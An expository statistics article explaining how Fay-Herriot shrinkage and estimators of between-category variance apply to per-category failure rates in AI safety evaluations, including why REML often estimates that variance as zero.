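# Fay-Herriot shrinkage for AI failure rates by category, and what to do when the between-category variance is estimated as zero

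## Why failure rates for single categories are unreliable

The Fay–Herriot model estimates many rates or averages at once when there is little data on each. Robert Fay and Roger Herriot, statisticians at the US Census Bureau, introduced it in 1979 to estimate incomes in very small places. Researchers now apply it to tests of AI systems, where an evaluator wants a separate failure rate for each kind of harmful request, type of task or group of users, but may have only a hundred graded responses for each. The model pulls every measured rate toward a value estimated from the other data. How far it pulls them depends on an estimate of how much the true rates differ. That estimate is often exactly zero, in which case the model gives every category the pooled rate, or the rate a regression predicts for it.

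### Evaluation by category

*Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (Kawano, Li and Parker, 2026) points out that a single headline score can hide large differences in a system's performance across categories. Evaluators therefore split their results by category, which is called disaggregated evaluation. A category is any group of evaluation items whose failure rate the evaluator reports separately. Other authors call it a slice, subgroup or domain, and official statisticians call it an area.

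Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the language model Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, shows why it helps to split failure rates by category. Anthropic sent the model harmful requests from 16 policy areas in seven languages. Without the standing instructions that the company adds in its own chat product, the model gave a harmless response 94.67% of the time, compared with 96.34% for the earlier Claude Opus 5. Most of that gap came from one area, illegal substances. The model would refuse the explicit request but then give related practical details. In one case it declined to name an injection dose but went on to describe how to make an injection safer. A developer who saw only the overall rate would know that the model had done worse, but not in which area.

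Splitting a test into categories leaves little data in each. In the same card, Anthropic describes a new test of influence operations with 16 scenarios and 10 conversations for each, or 160 in all. On long conversations about suicide and self-harm, Fable 5.1 responded appropriately 60% of the time and an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, did so 54% of the time, each give or take 14 percentage points. Those margins are too wide to tell whether the newer model is better.

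Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, also included 300 harmful single prompts about elections, 120 longer election conversations, and 112 malicious computer use tasks. Those tasks covered three risk areas, so each area had fewer than 40 if they were divided evenly. Failures were also few. Anthropic lists a harmless rate of 99.33% for Claude Fable 5 on the election prompts, which amounts to two failures in 300.

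With counts like these, a change from one model to the next is hard to interpret. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a drop in the model's score for hateful content in requests with images, which OpenAI notes is not statistically significant. In May 2026 OpenAI published category scores for GPT-5.5 Instant beside those of three earlier models. On extremism, the share of safe responses was 1.000, 0.981 and 1.000 for the earlier models and 0.943 for GPT-5.5 Instant. The apparent decline could reflect only three failures, since 53 prompts with zero, one, zero and three failures would produce these figures, although larger sets would fit too.

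### The direct estimate and its sampling variance

Suppose an evaluator grades n responses in category i. The direct estimate, y_i, is the share of those responses that failed, and it uses no data from other categories. It estimates the category's true failure rate, theta_i, which the literature defines in two slightly different ways. Kawano and colleagues define the true rate as the failure rate over a finite list of items, such as all the customer-support conversations that a deployed system handled in some period. Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024), in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, define it as the value that the direct estimate would approach if the category had unlimited items.

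Evaluators almost always use the prompts in a safety suite to represent the far larger set of requests that users might send. A suite of 100 prompts is a small sample of that set, so the failure rate measured on it has sampling error. There would be no sampling error if the evaluator cared only about those 100 prompts and ran them all, although the model's answers might still vary from run to run.

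How much the luck of the draw matters is easy to work out. Each graded response is either a failure, with probability p, or not, and the variance of one such outcome is p(1 − p). Averaging n independent outcomes divides the variance by n, so the sampling variance of the direct estimate is

V_i = p(1 − p)/n.

The evaluator doesn't know p, so uses the observed rate instead. This wrongly gives a variance of zero for a category with no failures. The square root of V_i is the standard error, the typical distance between the direct estimate and the true rate.

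The formula assumes that items are independent, but repeated runs of one prompt are not. In a test of malicious coding requests, Anthropic ran 61 prompts ten times each. The 610 outcomes carry less information than outcomes from 610 different prompts would, because a model that fails on a prompt once will tend to fail on it again. The formula also doesn't account for a biased choice of items. Kawano and colleagues illustrate this with PRISM, a collection of conversations in which users rated the responses of language models. They deliberately sampled rejected responses at about twice the rate of the others, then computed averages as if the sample were random. As the sample grew, the 95% intervals narrowed but the bias remained, and the intervals contained the truth well under 95% of the time.

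### Eight categories with 100 prompts each

A hypothetical evaluation with none of these complications has eight harm categories with 100 independent prompts each. The model fails on 1, 6, 2, 6, 4, 3, 6 and 4 prompts in the respective categories, or 32 of 800 overall, a mean failure rate of 4%.

| Failures in 100 prompts | Number of categories | Direct estimate | Standard error (points) | 95% Wilson interval |
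|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1% | 1.0 | 0.2 to 5.4% |
| 2 | 1 | 2% | 1.4 | 0.6 to 7.0% |
| 3 | 1 | 3% | 1.7 | 1.0 to 8.5% |
| 4 | 2 | 4% | 2.0 | 1.6 to 9.8% |
| 6 | 3 | 6% | 2.4 | 2.8 to 12.5% |

The last column gives the Wilson interval, which Fogliato and colleagues also use for direct estimates of accuracy. It contains every rate p within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, with the standard error computed at p. The textbook interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, can include impossible negative rates when failures are rare. For one failure in 100, it runs from about −1% to 3%. The Wilson interval avoids this, and for rare failures it extends further above the observed rate than below it.

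A true failure rate of 4% is compatible with the results for both the best and the worst categories, even though the worst failed six times as often. The interval for one failure extends up to 5.4%, and the interval for six extends down to 2.8%. Overlapping intervals don't prove that two rates are equal, so a direct comparison is fairer. If two categories with the same true rate produced seven failures between them, a split at least as uneven as one and six would occur about 12% of the time. That figure applies to a pair chosen in advance. Here the pair was chosen because it contains the extremes of eight categories, which would tend to be further apart even if all eight had the same true rate.

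Suppose all eight categories had a true failure rate of exactly 4%. In about 43% of repetitions, an evaluation of this size would still show at least one category with no more than one failure and at least one other with six or more. The ranking in the table may therefore be entirely noise. It may also reflect real differences, since true rates of 1% and 6% could easily produce the same counts. 100 prompts per category are too few to distinguish these explanations.

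Adding prompts makes the estimates more precise, but slowly, since halving the standard error takes four times as many. To estimate a rate near 4% to within one percentage point either way, an evaluator needs nearly 1,500 prompts per category, or almost 12,000 for all eight. If a program can check the answers, most of the cost is running the model. Kawano and colleagues cite a 2022 figure of up to $9,337 in fees for a single model on HELM, a large suite of benchmarks. If people must grade the responses, the evaluator also has to pay for their time. These costs recur with each new version of the model. For some subjects, such as rare medical conditions and regional dialects, Fogliato and colleagues note that an evaluator may not be able to find more questions.

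### Alone, pooled, or in between

With the data fixed, the evaluator can do three things. One is to report each category's failure rate using only that category's data, as in the table. These direct estimates are unbiased, meaning they are right on average over repeated samples. Fogliato and colleagues measure precision by the mean squared error, which equals the square of an estimate's bias plus its variance. A direct estimate's error is therefore all variance, which is large in a small category.

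Another option is to report the pooled rate, 4%, for every category. It is based on 800 prompts and has a Wilson interval of only 2.8% to 5.6%, so it is a good estimate of the average. But as an estimate for a particular category, it is off by however much that category differs from the average, and more prompts will not remove this error.

Whether the direct estimate or the pooled rate is more accurate depends on how far the category's true rate is from the average. At a rate near 4%, the sampling variance of a direct estimate from 100 prompts is 3.84 squared percentage points, and that of the pooled rate is 0.48. Pooling therefore has the smaller expected squared error only if the category's true rate is within roughly 1.8 points of the average. Publishing a figure of 4% for a category that really fails 10% of the time would be a bad mistake. The illegal-substances result for Fable 5.1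 shows that one category can account for most of a problem.

Pooling also assumes that a failure means about the same thing in every category, which is not always true. Anthropic grades the long conversations in each risk area against a rubric written for that area, and warns readers not to compare scores across areas. An average of such scores has no clear meaning, so there is little reason to shrink any score toward it.

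The remaining option is to give each category a weighted average of its own rate and the pooled rate, with more weight on its own rate where that rate is precise. If the evaluator knows something else about the categories, such as how earlier models did on them, a regression prediction can replace the pooled rate. The weights are hard to choose because they should depend on how far apart the true rates are, and the only direct evidence of that is the same eight noisy rates.

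### Official statistics for small places

Government statisticians had this problem long before AI evaluators did. Datta and Ghosh (2012), in *Small Area Shrinkage Estimation*, trace it to how surveys are planned. A statistical office designs a survey to be accurate at a high level, such as income per head for a whole state. Then someone wants the figure for every county, and there is no money for a second survey, so the office has to divide the same data into pieces too small to give reliable estimates. In the early 1990s, for example, the US Congress required poverty estimates at least every two years, starting in 1996, for states, counties, local jurisdictions and school districts.

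The field that developed to meet such requests is called small area estimation. An "area" can be a place or a group defined by age and sex. The field's central idea is "borrowing strength", which means using data from similar areas to make the estimate for each one more stable. Early estimators moved a county's average toward the state's. Later ones moved it toward a regression prediction built from administrative records and other sources.

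In 1956 the statistician Charles Stein showed that there is a better way to estimate three or more averages at once than using each sample average as it stands. If the data are normally distributed with equal variances, moving all the sample averages toward a common guess can lower the expected total squared error, whatever the true averages are. This guarantee applies only to the total error. The estimate for a single average that lies far from the others can become worse, which matters to anyone looking for the one dangerous category.

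Stein's result and its early extensions dealt with averages that were all measured with equal precision. Sample averages for places of different sizes differ in precision, and Datta and Ghosh credit Fay and Herriot with extending the idea to that case, shrinking toward a regression prediction. Their 1979 application covered places with fewer than 1,000 people. The 1970 census had asked only a sample of households about income, so a village of a few hundred people had very few answers. The Census Bureau could publish the village's own sample figure or use the average for the surrounding county. Fay and Herriot combined each place's sample figure with a regression prediction, and they presented evidence that the results had a smaller average error than either alternative. The bureau used the new figures as the basis for its updated estimates of income per head in the General Revenue Sharing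 Program, which distributed federal money to states and local governments.

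## How the Fay-Herriot estimator combines one category with the rest

Fay and Herriot's weights come from a model that separates sampling error from real differences between places. *Differential Privacy Guarantees in Small Area Estimation* (2026) still ranks this model among the most widely used of its kind. The model assumes normal distributions, but statisticians have often applied it to yes-or-no outcomes, and whether a graded response failed is one such outcome.

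### A sampling level and a linking level

For categories i = 1, …, m the model is

Level 1: y_i ~ N(theta_i, V_i)

Level 2: theta_i ~ N(x_i'beta, A)

where N(a, b) stands for a normal distribution with mean a and variance b. Yoshimori and Lahiri, in *A New Adjusted Residual Likelihood Method for the Fay-Herriot Small Area Model*, call level 1 the sampling model and level 2 the linking model. At level 1 the direct estimate scatters around the category's true rate, with the sampling variance V_i. At level 2 the true rates themselves scatter around a regression prediction, with the between-category variance A.

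x_i is a list of known facts about category i, called covariates, such as an earlier model's failure rate in that category. The list beta holds one coefficient for each covariate, and x_i'beta is the sum of each covariate times its coefficient. With no covariates, x_i is 1 and x_i'beta is the same mean for every category.

Put together, the two levels say that

y_i = x_i'beta + u_i + e_i,

where u_i is the category's real deviation from the prediction, with variance A, and e_i is the sampling error, with variance V_i. The evaluator sees only the sum of the two. If the prediction is 4% and the category measures 6%, the model has to divide those two extra points between a real difference and bad luck.

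### Deriving the weights

Suppose for the moment that the evaluator knows beta and A. Any weighted average of the direct estimate and the prediction has the form w·y_i + (1 − w)·x_i'beta, and it misses the true rate by w·e_i − (1 − w)·u_i. The two errors are independent and average zero, so the expected squared miss is

w²V_i + (1 − w)²A.

The first term is the cost of trusting noisy data and the second is the cost of ignoring a real difference. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives w·V_i = (1 − w)·A, and so w = A/(A + V_i). The best weighted average is therefore

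(1 − B_i)·y_i + B_i·x_i'beta, with B_i = V_i/(V_i + A).

The shrinkage factor B_i is the weight on the prediction. It is near 1 when the sampling noise is much larger than the real differences and near 0 when the noise is much smaller.

This derivation uses only means and variances, so it doesn't assume normal distributions. Datta and Ghosh prove a stronger result for equal sampling variances: even when the evaluator has to estimate beta, no other unbiased linear combination of the data has a smaller mean squared error, whatever the shape of the distributions. Statisticians call this estimator the best linear unbiased predictor, or BLUP. If both levels are normal, the same formula is also the Bayesian answer. Morris and Tang (2011), in *Estimating Random Effects via Adjustment for Density Maximization*, show that theta_i is then normal given the data, with the weighted average as its mean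 and V_i(1 − B_i) as its variance.

### The eight categories again

In the hypothetical evaluation of eight categories with 100 prompts each, the mean failure rate is 4%, and the sampling variance at that rate is 3.84 squared percentage points. Suppose experience with earlier models suggests that the true rates have a standard deviation of 2 points, so A = 4. (Estimating A from the eight rates is much harder.) Then B = 3.84/7.84, or 0.49, and each direct estimate gets a weight of 0.51.

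The three categories measured at 6% move down to 5.0%. The one at 1% moves up to 2.5%, those at 2% and 3% move up to 3.0% and 3.5%, and the two at 4% do not change. The worst categories now appear to fail about twice as often as the best one, compared with six times as often in the raw counts.

The weight depends on the number of prompts. Here is what happens to a category that measured 8%, if the mean is still 4% and A is still 4:

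| Prompts | Failures | V_i | Weight on the direct estimate | Shrunken estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2 | 15.36 | 0.21 | 4.8% |
| 100 | 8 | 3.84 | 0.51 | 6.0% |
| 1,000 | 80 | 0.38 | 0.91 | 7.6% |

With V_i = 384/n and A = 4, the weight on the direct estimate is n/(n + 96). Shrinking is then the same as adding 96 imaginary prompts to the category, 4% of which fail, and recomputing the rate. The imaginary prompts largely determine the estimate when the category has 25 real prompts, but have little effect when it has 1,000.

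When categories differ in size, shrinkage can reorder them. Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, applied the unequal-variance formula to blood tests for toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, in 36 cities in El Salvador. The city with the highest measured prevalence was 29% above what its age structure predicted, but its standard error was 30 points, so its estimate shrank to 3.5% above and its rank fell to twelfth. The city with the second-highest measurement was 21% above, with a standard error of only 4 points. Its estimate shrank much less and became the highest. An evaluator who ranks harm categories by raw failure rate can easily put a tiny category at the top because its rate is similarly noisy.

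### Estimating the regression prediction

In practice the evaluator has to estimate beta too. The deviation of y_i from its prediction has variance A + V_i, since it contains both the real difference and the sampling error. Generalised least squares weights each category by the inverse of that variance:

beta-hat = (Σ x_i x_i'/(A + V_i))⁻¹ Σ x_i y_i/(A + V_i).

With no covariates, this is a weighted mean of the direct estimates. If the sampling variances are also equal, it is the simple mean, which is 4% in the example.

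With A = 4, a category with 1,000 prompts gets about 4.4 times as much weight in the mean as one with 25, although it has 40 times the data. More prompts make the estimate of that category's own rate more precise, but it is still only one category, and its true rate may be far from the mean. If A were zero, all the categories would share one true rate (or one regression line), and the larger category would get 40 times as much weight. The mean would then be total failures divided by total prompts, assuming the same p(1 − p) for every category.

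### Three sources of error

Replacing A and beta by estimates gives what the literature calls the empirical best linear unbiased predictor, or EBLUP. It is less accurate than the ideal formula, because the evaluator now has three things to get wrong. Yoshimori and Lahiri give its mean squared error as approximately g_1i + g_2i + g_3i, where

g_1i = A·V_i/(A + V_i),

g_2i = B_i² · x_i'(Σ_j x_j x_j'/(A + V_j))⁻¹ x_i,

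g_3i = V_i²/(A + V_i)³ · Var(A-hat).

The term g_1i is the error that would remain if the evaluator knew both beta and A. It equals V_i(1 − B_i), so it is always below V_i, the sampling variance of the direct estimate. Estimating beta adds the error g_2i, and estimating A adds g_3i. If the evaluator estimates A by restricted maximum likelihood (REML), the usual method, Var(A-hat) is approximately 2/Σ_j 1/(A + V_j)². Both g_2i and g_3i shrink roughly in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of categories, but g_1i doesn't depend on m.

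For the eight categories, the three terms are 1.96, 0.24 and 0.47, which give the combined estimate an expected squared error of 2.66. The direct estimate has a squared error of 3.84. Giving every category the mean rate has an expected squared error of 3.98, because it ignores real differences between categories, which have a variance of 4. The combined estimate therefore has about 30% less squared error than the direct estimate, the better of the two alternatives. The typical error falls from just under 2 points to about 1.6. This gain is useful, but much smaller than the gain from using 1,000 prompts instead of 100.

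An evaluator who reports only g_1i, as if A and the mean were known, understates the squared error by about a quarter. Putting the estimate of A into g_1i also makes that term too small on average, by about g_3i. The standard correction with REML therefore counts g_3i twice.

### What covariates do

Fay and Herriot had more than a general average to shrink their small-place estimates toward. Fay (2024), in *The Area-Level Model*, recalls that most places had figures for housing value and for income on tax returns, along with the surrounding county's income per head. The Census Bureau had previously just used the county's figure for places with fewer than 500 people.

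Good covariates help by reducing A, the variance between categories that the regression doesn't explain, which gives the prediction more weight. They also change the value each estimate is shrunk toward. If earlier models did badly on illegal substances, the regression can predict 7% for that category, and shrinkage will then raise a measured 6% that it would have lowered without the covariates.

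How much a covariate helps depends on the number of categories. Suppose an earlier model's failure rates explain three quarters of the variance in the true rates, so that A falls from 4 to 1. The first term of the error then falls from 1.96 to 0.79. But there is now a slope to estimate as well as a mean, so with eight categories the average total error falls only from 2.66 to 2.32. With 80 categories it would fall from 2.03 to 0.95. A covariate unrelated to the true rates would raise the error from 2.66 to 2.90 with eight categories.

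Covariates also help some categories more than others. Datta and Ghosh estimate median family incomes for 15 southeastern US states, with a census-based income figure as the only covariate. In a version that gives every state the same sampling variance, the estimated mean squared error is between 21% and 62% lower than that variance. Maryland gains the least. It has the highest covariate value, where the regression line's height is estimated least precisely, so its g_2i is about seven times Delaware's. A harm category whose covariates are unlike all the others' would have the same problem.

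Informative covariates for AI evaluations are hard to find. Fogliato and colleagues predicted the accuracy of several language models on each topic from a numerical representation of the topic's text, the models' own confidence scores, and a separate baseline for each model and task. When they removed these groups of features one at a time, the predictions worsened most without the baselines and the confidence scores, and changed little without the text representations. The regression had mostly captured which models were better overall, and little about which topics were hard.

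### Stein's estimator and the total error

When all the sampling variances are equal, the Fay–Herriot estimate takes the form of an older one. In 1961 James and Stein, in *Estimation with Quadratic Loss*, turned Stein's 1956 result into an explicit formula. A later variant, which shrinks toward the average of the data and needs at least four means, sets

B-hat = (m − 3)·V/S,

where S is the sum of squared deviations of the direct estimates from their average. S is on average (m − 1)(V + A), so V/S tracks V/(V + A), and the formula gets the shrinkage factor from the data without anyone having to supply A. For the eight categories S is 26 and B-hat is 0.74. The categories at 6% would move to 4.5%, further than they did with A = 4, because the eight measured rates lie closer together than they usually would if A were that large. Datta and Ghosh derive the exact expected error of this estimator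 under the two-level model. If A really is 4, it comes to 2.66 per category, the same as the three-term approximation.

The exact guarantee does not necessarily hold in Fay and Herriot's case, where each category has its own V_i and therefore its own B_i.

Vassend, Sober and Fitelson, in *The Philosophical Significance of Stein's Paradox*, use an argument from the statistician Stephen Stigler to explain why pulling estimates together reduces the total error. On a plot of true rates against measured ones, reporting the measured rates unchanged amounts to using the line that best predicts a measurement from a true rate. The evaluator needs to predict a true rate from a measurement, and the best line for that is flatter. Under the two-level model its slope is A/(A + V), which is 1 − B. Measured rates are more spread out than true rates because they contain noise as well as real differences,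 and the flatter line removes the excess spread.

Efron and Morris demonstrated the effect by using 18 baseball players' batting averages (the share of attempts that produce a hit) after 45 attempts each to predict their averages for the rest of the season. On a scale that equalises the sampling variances, the raw averages had a total squared error of 17.56 and the shrunken ones 5.01. Shrinkage improved 15 of the 18 predictions. One exception was Roberto Clemente, whom Efron and Morris included because he was an unusually good hitter. He hit .400 in his first 45 attempts and .346 over the rest of the season. Shrinkage predicted .290, which was slightly further off than his raw average.

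The guarantee is only collective, as *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (2026) puts it, and the arithmetic shows where the losses fall. If a category's true rate lies d points from the mean, and the evaluator knows the mean and A, the shrunken estimate has an expected squared error of

(1 − B)²V + B²d².

The shrunk estimate's expected squared error is smaller than V only if d² is less than V + 2A. In the example, the limit is 3.4 points from the mean, compared with about 1.8 points for full pooling. These figures use a fixed sampling variance of 3.84, although the real variance rises with the failure rate. Allowing for that, shrinkage helps categories with true rates between roughly 1.7% and 9%, and the category's own data do better on average outside that range.

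So whether to shrink depends on what the evaluator wants to know. In *Shrink Responsibly*, a review of these methods in economics, Hull and Kolesár (2026) recommend shrinkage for decisions about many units at once, such as picking out the low performers among all of a district's teachers. They say ordinary regression is enough to estimate the effect of one particular teacher. The same distinction applies to AI evaluations, where the evaluator may be making decisions about many harm categories or may care about only one.

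### What each assumption contributes

**Known sampling variances.** The direct estimates alone can be used to estimate only the sum A + V_i. If they vary around the prediction with a variance of 7, A could be 3 and V_i 4, or the reverse, and the two cases need quite different shrinkage. Datta and Ghosh point out that the model cannot separate A from V_i unless V_i comes from another source. For the 1970 census figures, Fay recalls, V_i came from a formula based on income and population size, which the bureau had fitted to data from eight states.

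An AI evaluator can calculate V_i as p(1 − p)/n, but the result depends on which p is used. The calculations above use the pooled 4% for every category. If they used each category's own measured rate, the category with one failure would have a sampling variance of about 1 and a weight of 0.80. Its estimate would be 1.6% instead of 2.5%, even with the mean held at 4%. The formula would give that category's result more weight because its count happened to be low.

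The model assumes that the deviations u_i are exchangeable. It treats them as independent draws from one distribution, so before seeing the results, nobody could say which categories will be above their predictions. This assumption justifies using a single variance A for every category. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026) criticises this as rigid, because one variance then governs how strongly the model pools every area. If seven categories are nearly identical and the eighth is very different, A will be too large for the seven and too small for the eighth.

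Using a single mean and variance also assumes that true rates are unrelated to how precisely the evaluator measured them. Hull and Kolesár call this precision independence. It can fail for schools, because better schools may attract more students, which makes the estimates of their quality more precise. It will also fail in a safety evaluation if the developer writes extra prompts for the areas where earlier models failed. Large categories would then tend to have high failure rates, and the general mean would be the wrong value to shrink them toward. Including the earlier failure rates as a covariate should correct much of this problem.

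The analyst has to judge which categories belong together, because Stein's guarantee of lower expected total error holds even for unrelated quantities. Vassend and colleagues repeat a well-known example that adds the share of foreign cars in Chicago to the 18 batting averages. They show that a measured 40% share of foreign cars gets pulled down toward the batters' average of about 27%. If the analyst records the 60% share of domestic cars instead, that gets pulled down too, and the two estimates then add up to less than 100%. Expected total error falls either way, so a lower expected total is poor evidence that the estimate for any one category makes sense.

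Normality is the assumption that matters least for the estimates themselves, because the weights depend only on variances. James and Stein state a version of their result for distributions that aren't normal. Hull and Kolesár use the normal model as a working model to suggest a good formula. They show that the formula often still performs well when normality fails, or when the true effects are fixed rather than random.

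The normality assumption matters more for statements about uncertainty. *Mean Squared Prediction Error Estimators of EBLUP of a Small Area Mean* (2024) reports simulations in which neither the sampling errors nor the deviations were normal. With skewed deviations, a standard estimator of the mean squared error was roughly 1% to 6% too low, depending on the group of areas. This bias is small, but failure rates near zero are a harder case, because a normal distribution with a mean of 4% and a standard deviation of 2 points puts about 2% of true rates below zero.

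One remedy is to model the log-odds of failure, log(p/(1 − p)), which can take any value. Fuglstad, Li and Wakefield (2021), in *The Two Cultures for Prevalence Mapping*, describe two ways to do this for proportions such as vaccination coverage. The first is to transform the direct estimates, which introduces some bias in small samples and is impossible for a category with no failures, because the logarithm of zero is not finite. The second is to leave the direct estimates alone and use log-odds only at level 2. This works even when the measured rate is zero, provided that the sampling variance comes from something other than the category's own zero count.

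## How the between-category variance is estimated, and why it comes out at zero

The weights for the eight hypothetical categories assumed A = 4, a guess based on experience with earlier models. An evaluator without that experience has to estimate A from the measured rates. For these eight categories, the usual method, REML, gives an estimate of exactly zero.

### Observed spread and expected noise

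The evaluator knows roughly how much the measured rates would vary from sampling error alone, so any variation beyond that is evidence of real differences between categories. All the common estimators of A compare the observed variation with the amount expected from sampling error.

Even a single category gives an estimate of A, though a very imprecise one. The squared deviation of y_i from the prediction x_i'beta is A + V_i on average, so an evaluator who knew x_i'beta could subtract V_i from the squared deviation to get an unbiased estimate of A. According to Morris and Tang, this estimate has a variance of 2(A + V_i)², so its standard error is always larger than A.

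In the example, V is 3.84. The category with one failure is 3 points below the mean, so its estimate is 9 − 3.84 = 5.16. The four categories with two or six failures are 2 points from the mean, so their estimates are 0.16 each. The estimate is −2.84 for the category with three failures and −3.84 for each of the two with four. A true variance can't be negative, but these estimates must sometimes fall below zero to be right on average.

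Combining the eight categories reduces the error. The squared deviations of their measured rates from the average rate add up to S = 26. The evaluator divides this by 7 instead of 8 because deviations from the average of the same eight rates tend to be slightly smaller than deviations from the unknown true mean. The result is 26/7 = 3.71. Sampling error alone would give 3.84 on average, so the measured rates are a little closer together than noise alone would typically make them. The estimate of A, the between-category variance, is 3.71 − 3.84 = −0.13, which the evaluator replaces with zero because a variance can't be negative.

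This estimate is still very imprecise. Before negative values are set to zero, its standard error is (A + V)√(2/(m − 1)). With eight categories, that is 2.1 if A is zero and 4.2 if A is 4, which is larger than A itself. Reducing the standard error to half of A in the second case would take about 32 categories with 100 prompts each.

The ratio S/V, 6.77 here, is Pearson's chi-square statistic for the standard test of whether several proportions are equal. When all categories have the same number of prompts, the estimate of A is zero whenever this statistic is no larger than its degrees of freedom, which is 7 for eight categories.

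### Four estimators

Li (2007), in *Small Area Estimation*, reviews the four estimators in common use. They differ mainly in how much weight they give to categories with few prompts.

The simplest is a method that Prasad and Rao published in 1990. It fits an ordinary regression that weights all categories equally, then compares the squared residuals with their expected size under sampling error alone:

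A-hat = [Σ r_i² − Σ V_i(1 − h_i)]/(m − p).

Here r_i is the residual, the measured rate minus the predicted one, and p is the number of regression coefficients. The leverage h_i is the influence that a category's own rate has on its prediction. With no covariates it is 1/m. If the formula gives a negative number, the estimate is zero.

Fay and Herriot's own method divides each squared residual by its approximate expected size. It looks for the value of A that satisfies

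Σ r_i²/(A + V_i) = m − p.

The residuals depend on beta-hat, which depends on A, so a computer has to solve the equation by repeated approximation. The left side falls as A rises, so if it is already below m − p at A = 0, no positive A solves the equation and the estimate is zero. Both methods use squared residuals, so one extreme category can have a large effect on the estimate. Chatterjee (2018) develops versions that are more robust to outliers.

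Maximum likelihood (ML) chooses the value of A that makes the observed rates most probable. Morris and Tang describe the ML estimate, when the predictions are known, as an average of the single-category estimates, each weighted by the inverse of its variance. The weights depend on A, so this calculation also takes several rounds. ML ignores the error in beta-hat, so its estimates tend to be too low. For the eight categories, it divides 26 by 8 instead of 7, which gives an estimate for A of −0.59 before truncation.

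REML corrects this by using only differences among the measured rates that don't depend on beta. Apart from a constant, the logarithm of its likelihood is

ℓ(A) = −½ Σ log(A + V_i) − ½ log|Σ x_i x_i'/(A + V_i)| − ½ Σ r_i²/(A + V_i).

The first term favours small values of A, and the last favours large ones when the residuals are large. The middle term, which ML leaves out, corrects for estimating beta. The vertical bars denote a determinant, and with no covariates the quantity inside them is the sum of 1/(A + V_i). Rubin-Bleuer and You (2016), in *Comparison of some positive variance estimators for the Fay-Herriot small area model*, say that analysts use REML most often because of this correction, and that REML has very little bias and needs few iterations.

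The four methods can give quite different answers when categories differ in size. Suppose four categories have 25 prompts each, with one failure in each category (4%). Four others have 400 prompts each, with 8, 12, 20 and 24 failures (2%, 3%, 5% and 6%). With sampling variances based on the pooled rate of 4%, Prasad and Rao's estimate of A is zero, Fay and Herriot's is 0.5, ML's is 1.2 and REML's is 1.7.

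The small categories cause the disagreement. Each has a standard error of 3.9 points, so it is a coincidence that all four came out at exactly 4%. That coincidence greatly lowers Prasad and Rao's estimate of the between-category variance but has little effect on the REML estimate. Near A = 0, REML gives a large category's squared residual 256 times the weight of a small category's, compared with 16 times in Fay and Herriot's equation.

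Li's simulations show the same weakness in Prasad and Rao's method. She generated 10,000 data sets of 15 areas each, in five groups of three, with a true A of 1. The sampling variances ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 in one version and from 0.1 to 4.0 in another, where only one group had the highest value. The table gives the share of data sets in which each method's estimate was zero.

| Method | Sampling variances 0.3 to 0.7 | Sampling variances 0.1 to 4.0 |
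|---|---|---|
| Prasad–Rao | 1.0% | 12.2% |
| Fay–Herriot | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| ML | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| REML | 0.8% | 1.0% |

In the second version, the three noisiest areas account for about three quarters of the variance of Prasad and Rao's sum of squares, which makes their method a poor choice for an evaluator whose categories differ greatly in size. REML's rate of zeros is low partly because Li set A above the sampling variance in most of her areas. REML may produce zeros more often in safety evaluations with few prompts and rare failures.

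### When the likelihood peaks at zero

With equal sampling variances and no covariates, the REML log-likelihood simplifies to

ℓ(A) = −½(m − 1) log(A + V) − S/(2(A + V)).

This curve has a single peak, where A + V equals S/(m − 1). If S/(m − 1) is smaller than V, the peak is at a negative value of A. A variance can't be negative, and the curve falls as A increases from zero, so the REML estimate is zero. For the eight categories, V is 3.84, so REML gives zero whenever S is at most 7 × 3.84 = 26.88. S is 26, so the estimate is zero.

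With unequal variances, the slope of the log-likelihood at A = 0 is zero or negative when

Σ r_i²/V_i² ≤ Σ (1 − h_i)/V_i,

where the residuals and leverages now come from a regression that weights each category by 1/V_i. The right side is the average value that the left side would have if A were zero. So REML can give zero only when this weighted spread is no larger than the average for pure noise. A negative slope guarantees only a local peak at zero, as Morris and Tang note. When the variances are unequal, there could be a higher peak further along, so it is worth plotting the whole curve.

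A small change in the data can make the estimate positive. Suppose one of the 32 failures had occurred in a category with six failures instead of one with four, so that the two categories had seven and three. S would then be 32, and the estimate of A would be 32/7 − 3.84 = 0.73. Each direct estimate would get a weight of 0.16 instead of zero.

Very different results can all give an estimate of zero. Suppose seven categories had three or four failures each and the eighth had eight, again 32 in total. S would be only 20, because the seven similar categories offset the unusual one. The estimate would still be zero, even though one category failed at least twice as often as any other. With nine failures in that category and 23 among the rest, the estimate would be only 0.45.

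The likelihood curve for the original eight categories is also rather flat. The likelihood at A = 1 is 90% of its value at zero. At A = 4 it is 46%, and at A = 8 it is 19%. The REML estimate gives only the location of the peak, so an evaluator who sees just the estimate can't tell how slowly the likelihood falls as A increases from zero.

James and Stein's method gave a shrinkage factor of 0.74 for these categories, while REML's estimate of A gives a factor of 1. The formulas differ only in that REML's uses m − 1 where James and Stein's uses m − 3, so REML's factor is 1.03 here before it is truncated to 1. James and Stein's factor is right on average, whereas REML's factor before truncation averages 1.4 times the correct value when there are eight categories.

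Morris and Tang explain that this happens because the shrinkage factor is not a linear function of A. If A is really 4, the correct factor is 0.49. Underestimating A by 3 raises the factor to 0.79, but overestimating it by 3 lowers it only to 0.35. Even an unbiased estimate of A therefore produces too much shrinkage on average.

### How large A could still be

An upper limit for A can be calculated from S/(V + A), which under the model has a chi-square distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom. With 7 degrees of freedom, a chi-square variable falls below 2.17 5% of the time. Setting 26/(3.84 + A) equal to 2.17 gives an approximate one-sided 95% upper limit for A of 8.2. That is a between-category standard deviation of nearly 2.9 percentage points, around a mean failure rate of 4%.

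A zero estimate is therefore not evidence that the categories have equal failure rates, and an evaluator who reports one should also report the upper limit for the between-category variance.

A significance test doesn't settle whether A is zero either. Molina, Rao and Datta (2015), in *Small area estimation under a Fay-Herriot model with preliminary testing*, describe a test of A = 0 that compares Σ r_i²/V_i with a chi-square distribution on m − p degrees of freedom. For the eight categories the statistic is again 6.77, far below the 14.07 needed for significance at the 5% level. But if A were 4, the test would be significant in only 44% of evaluations.

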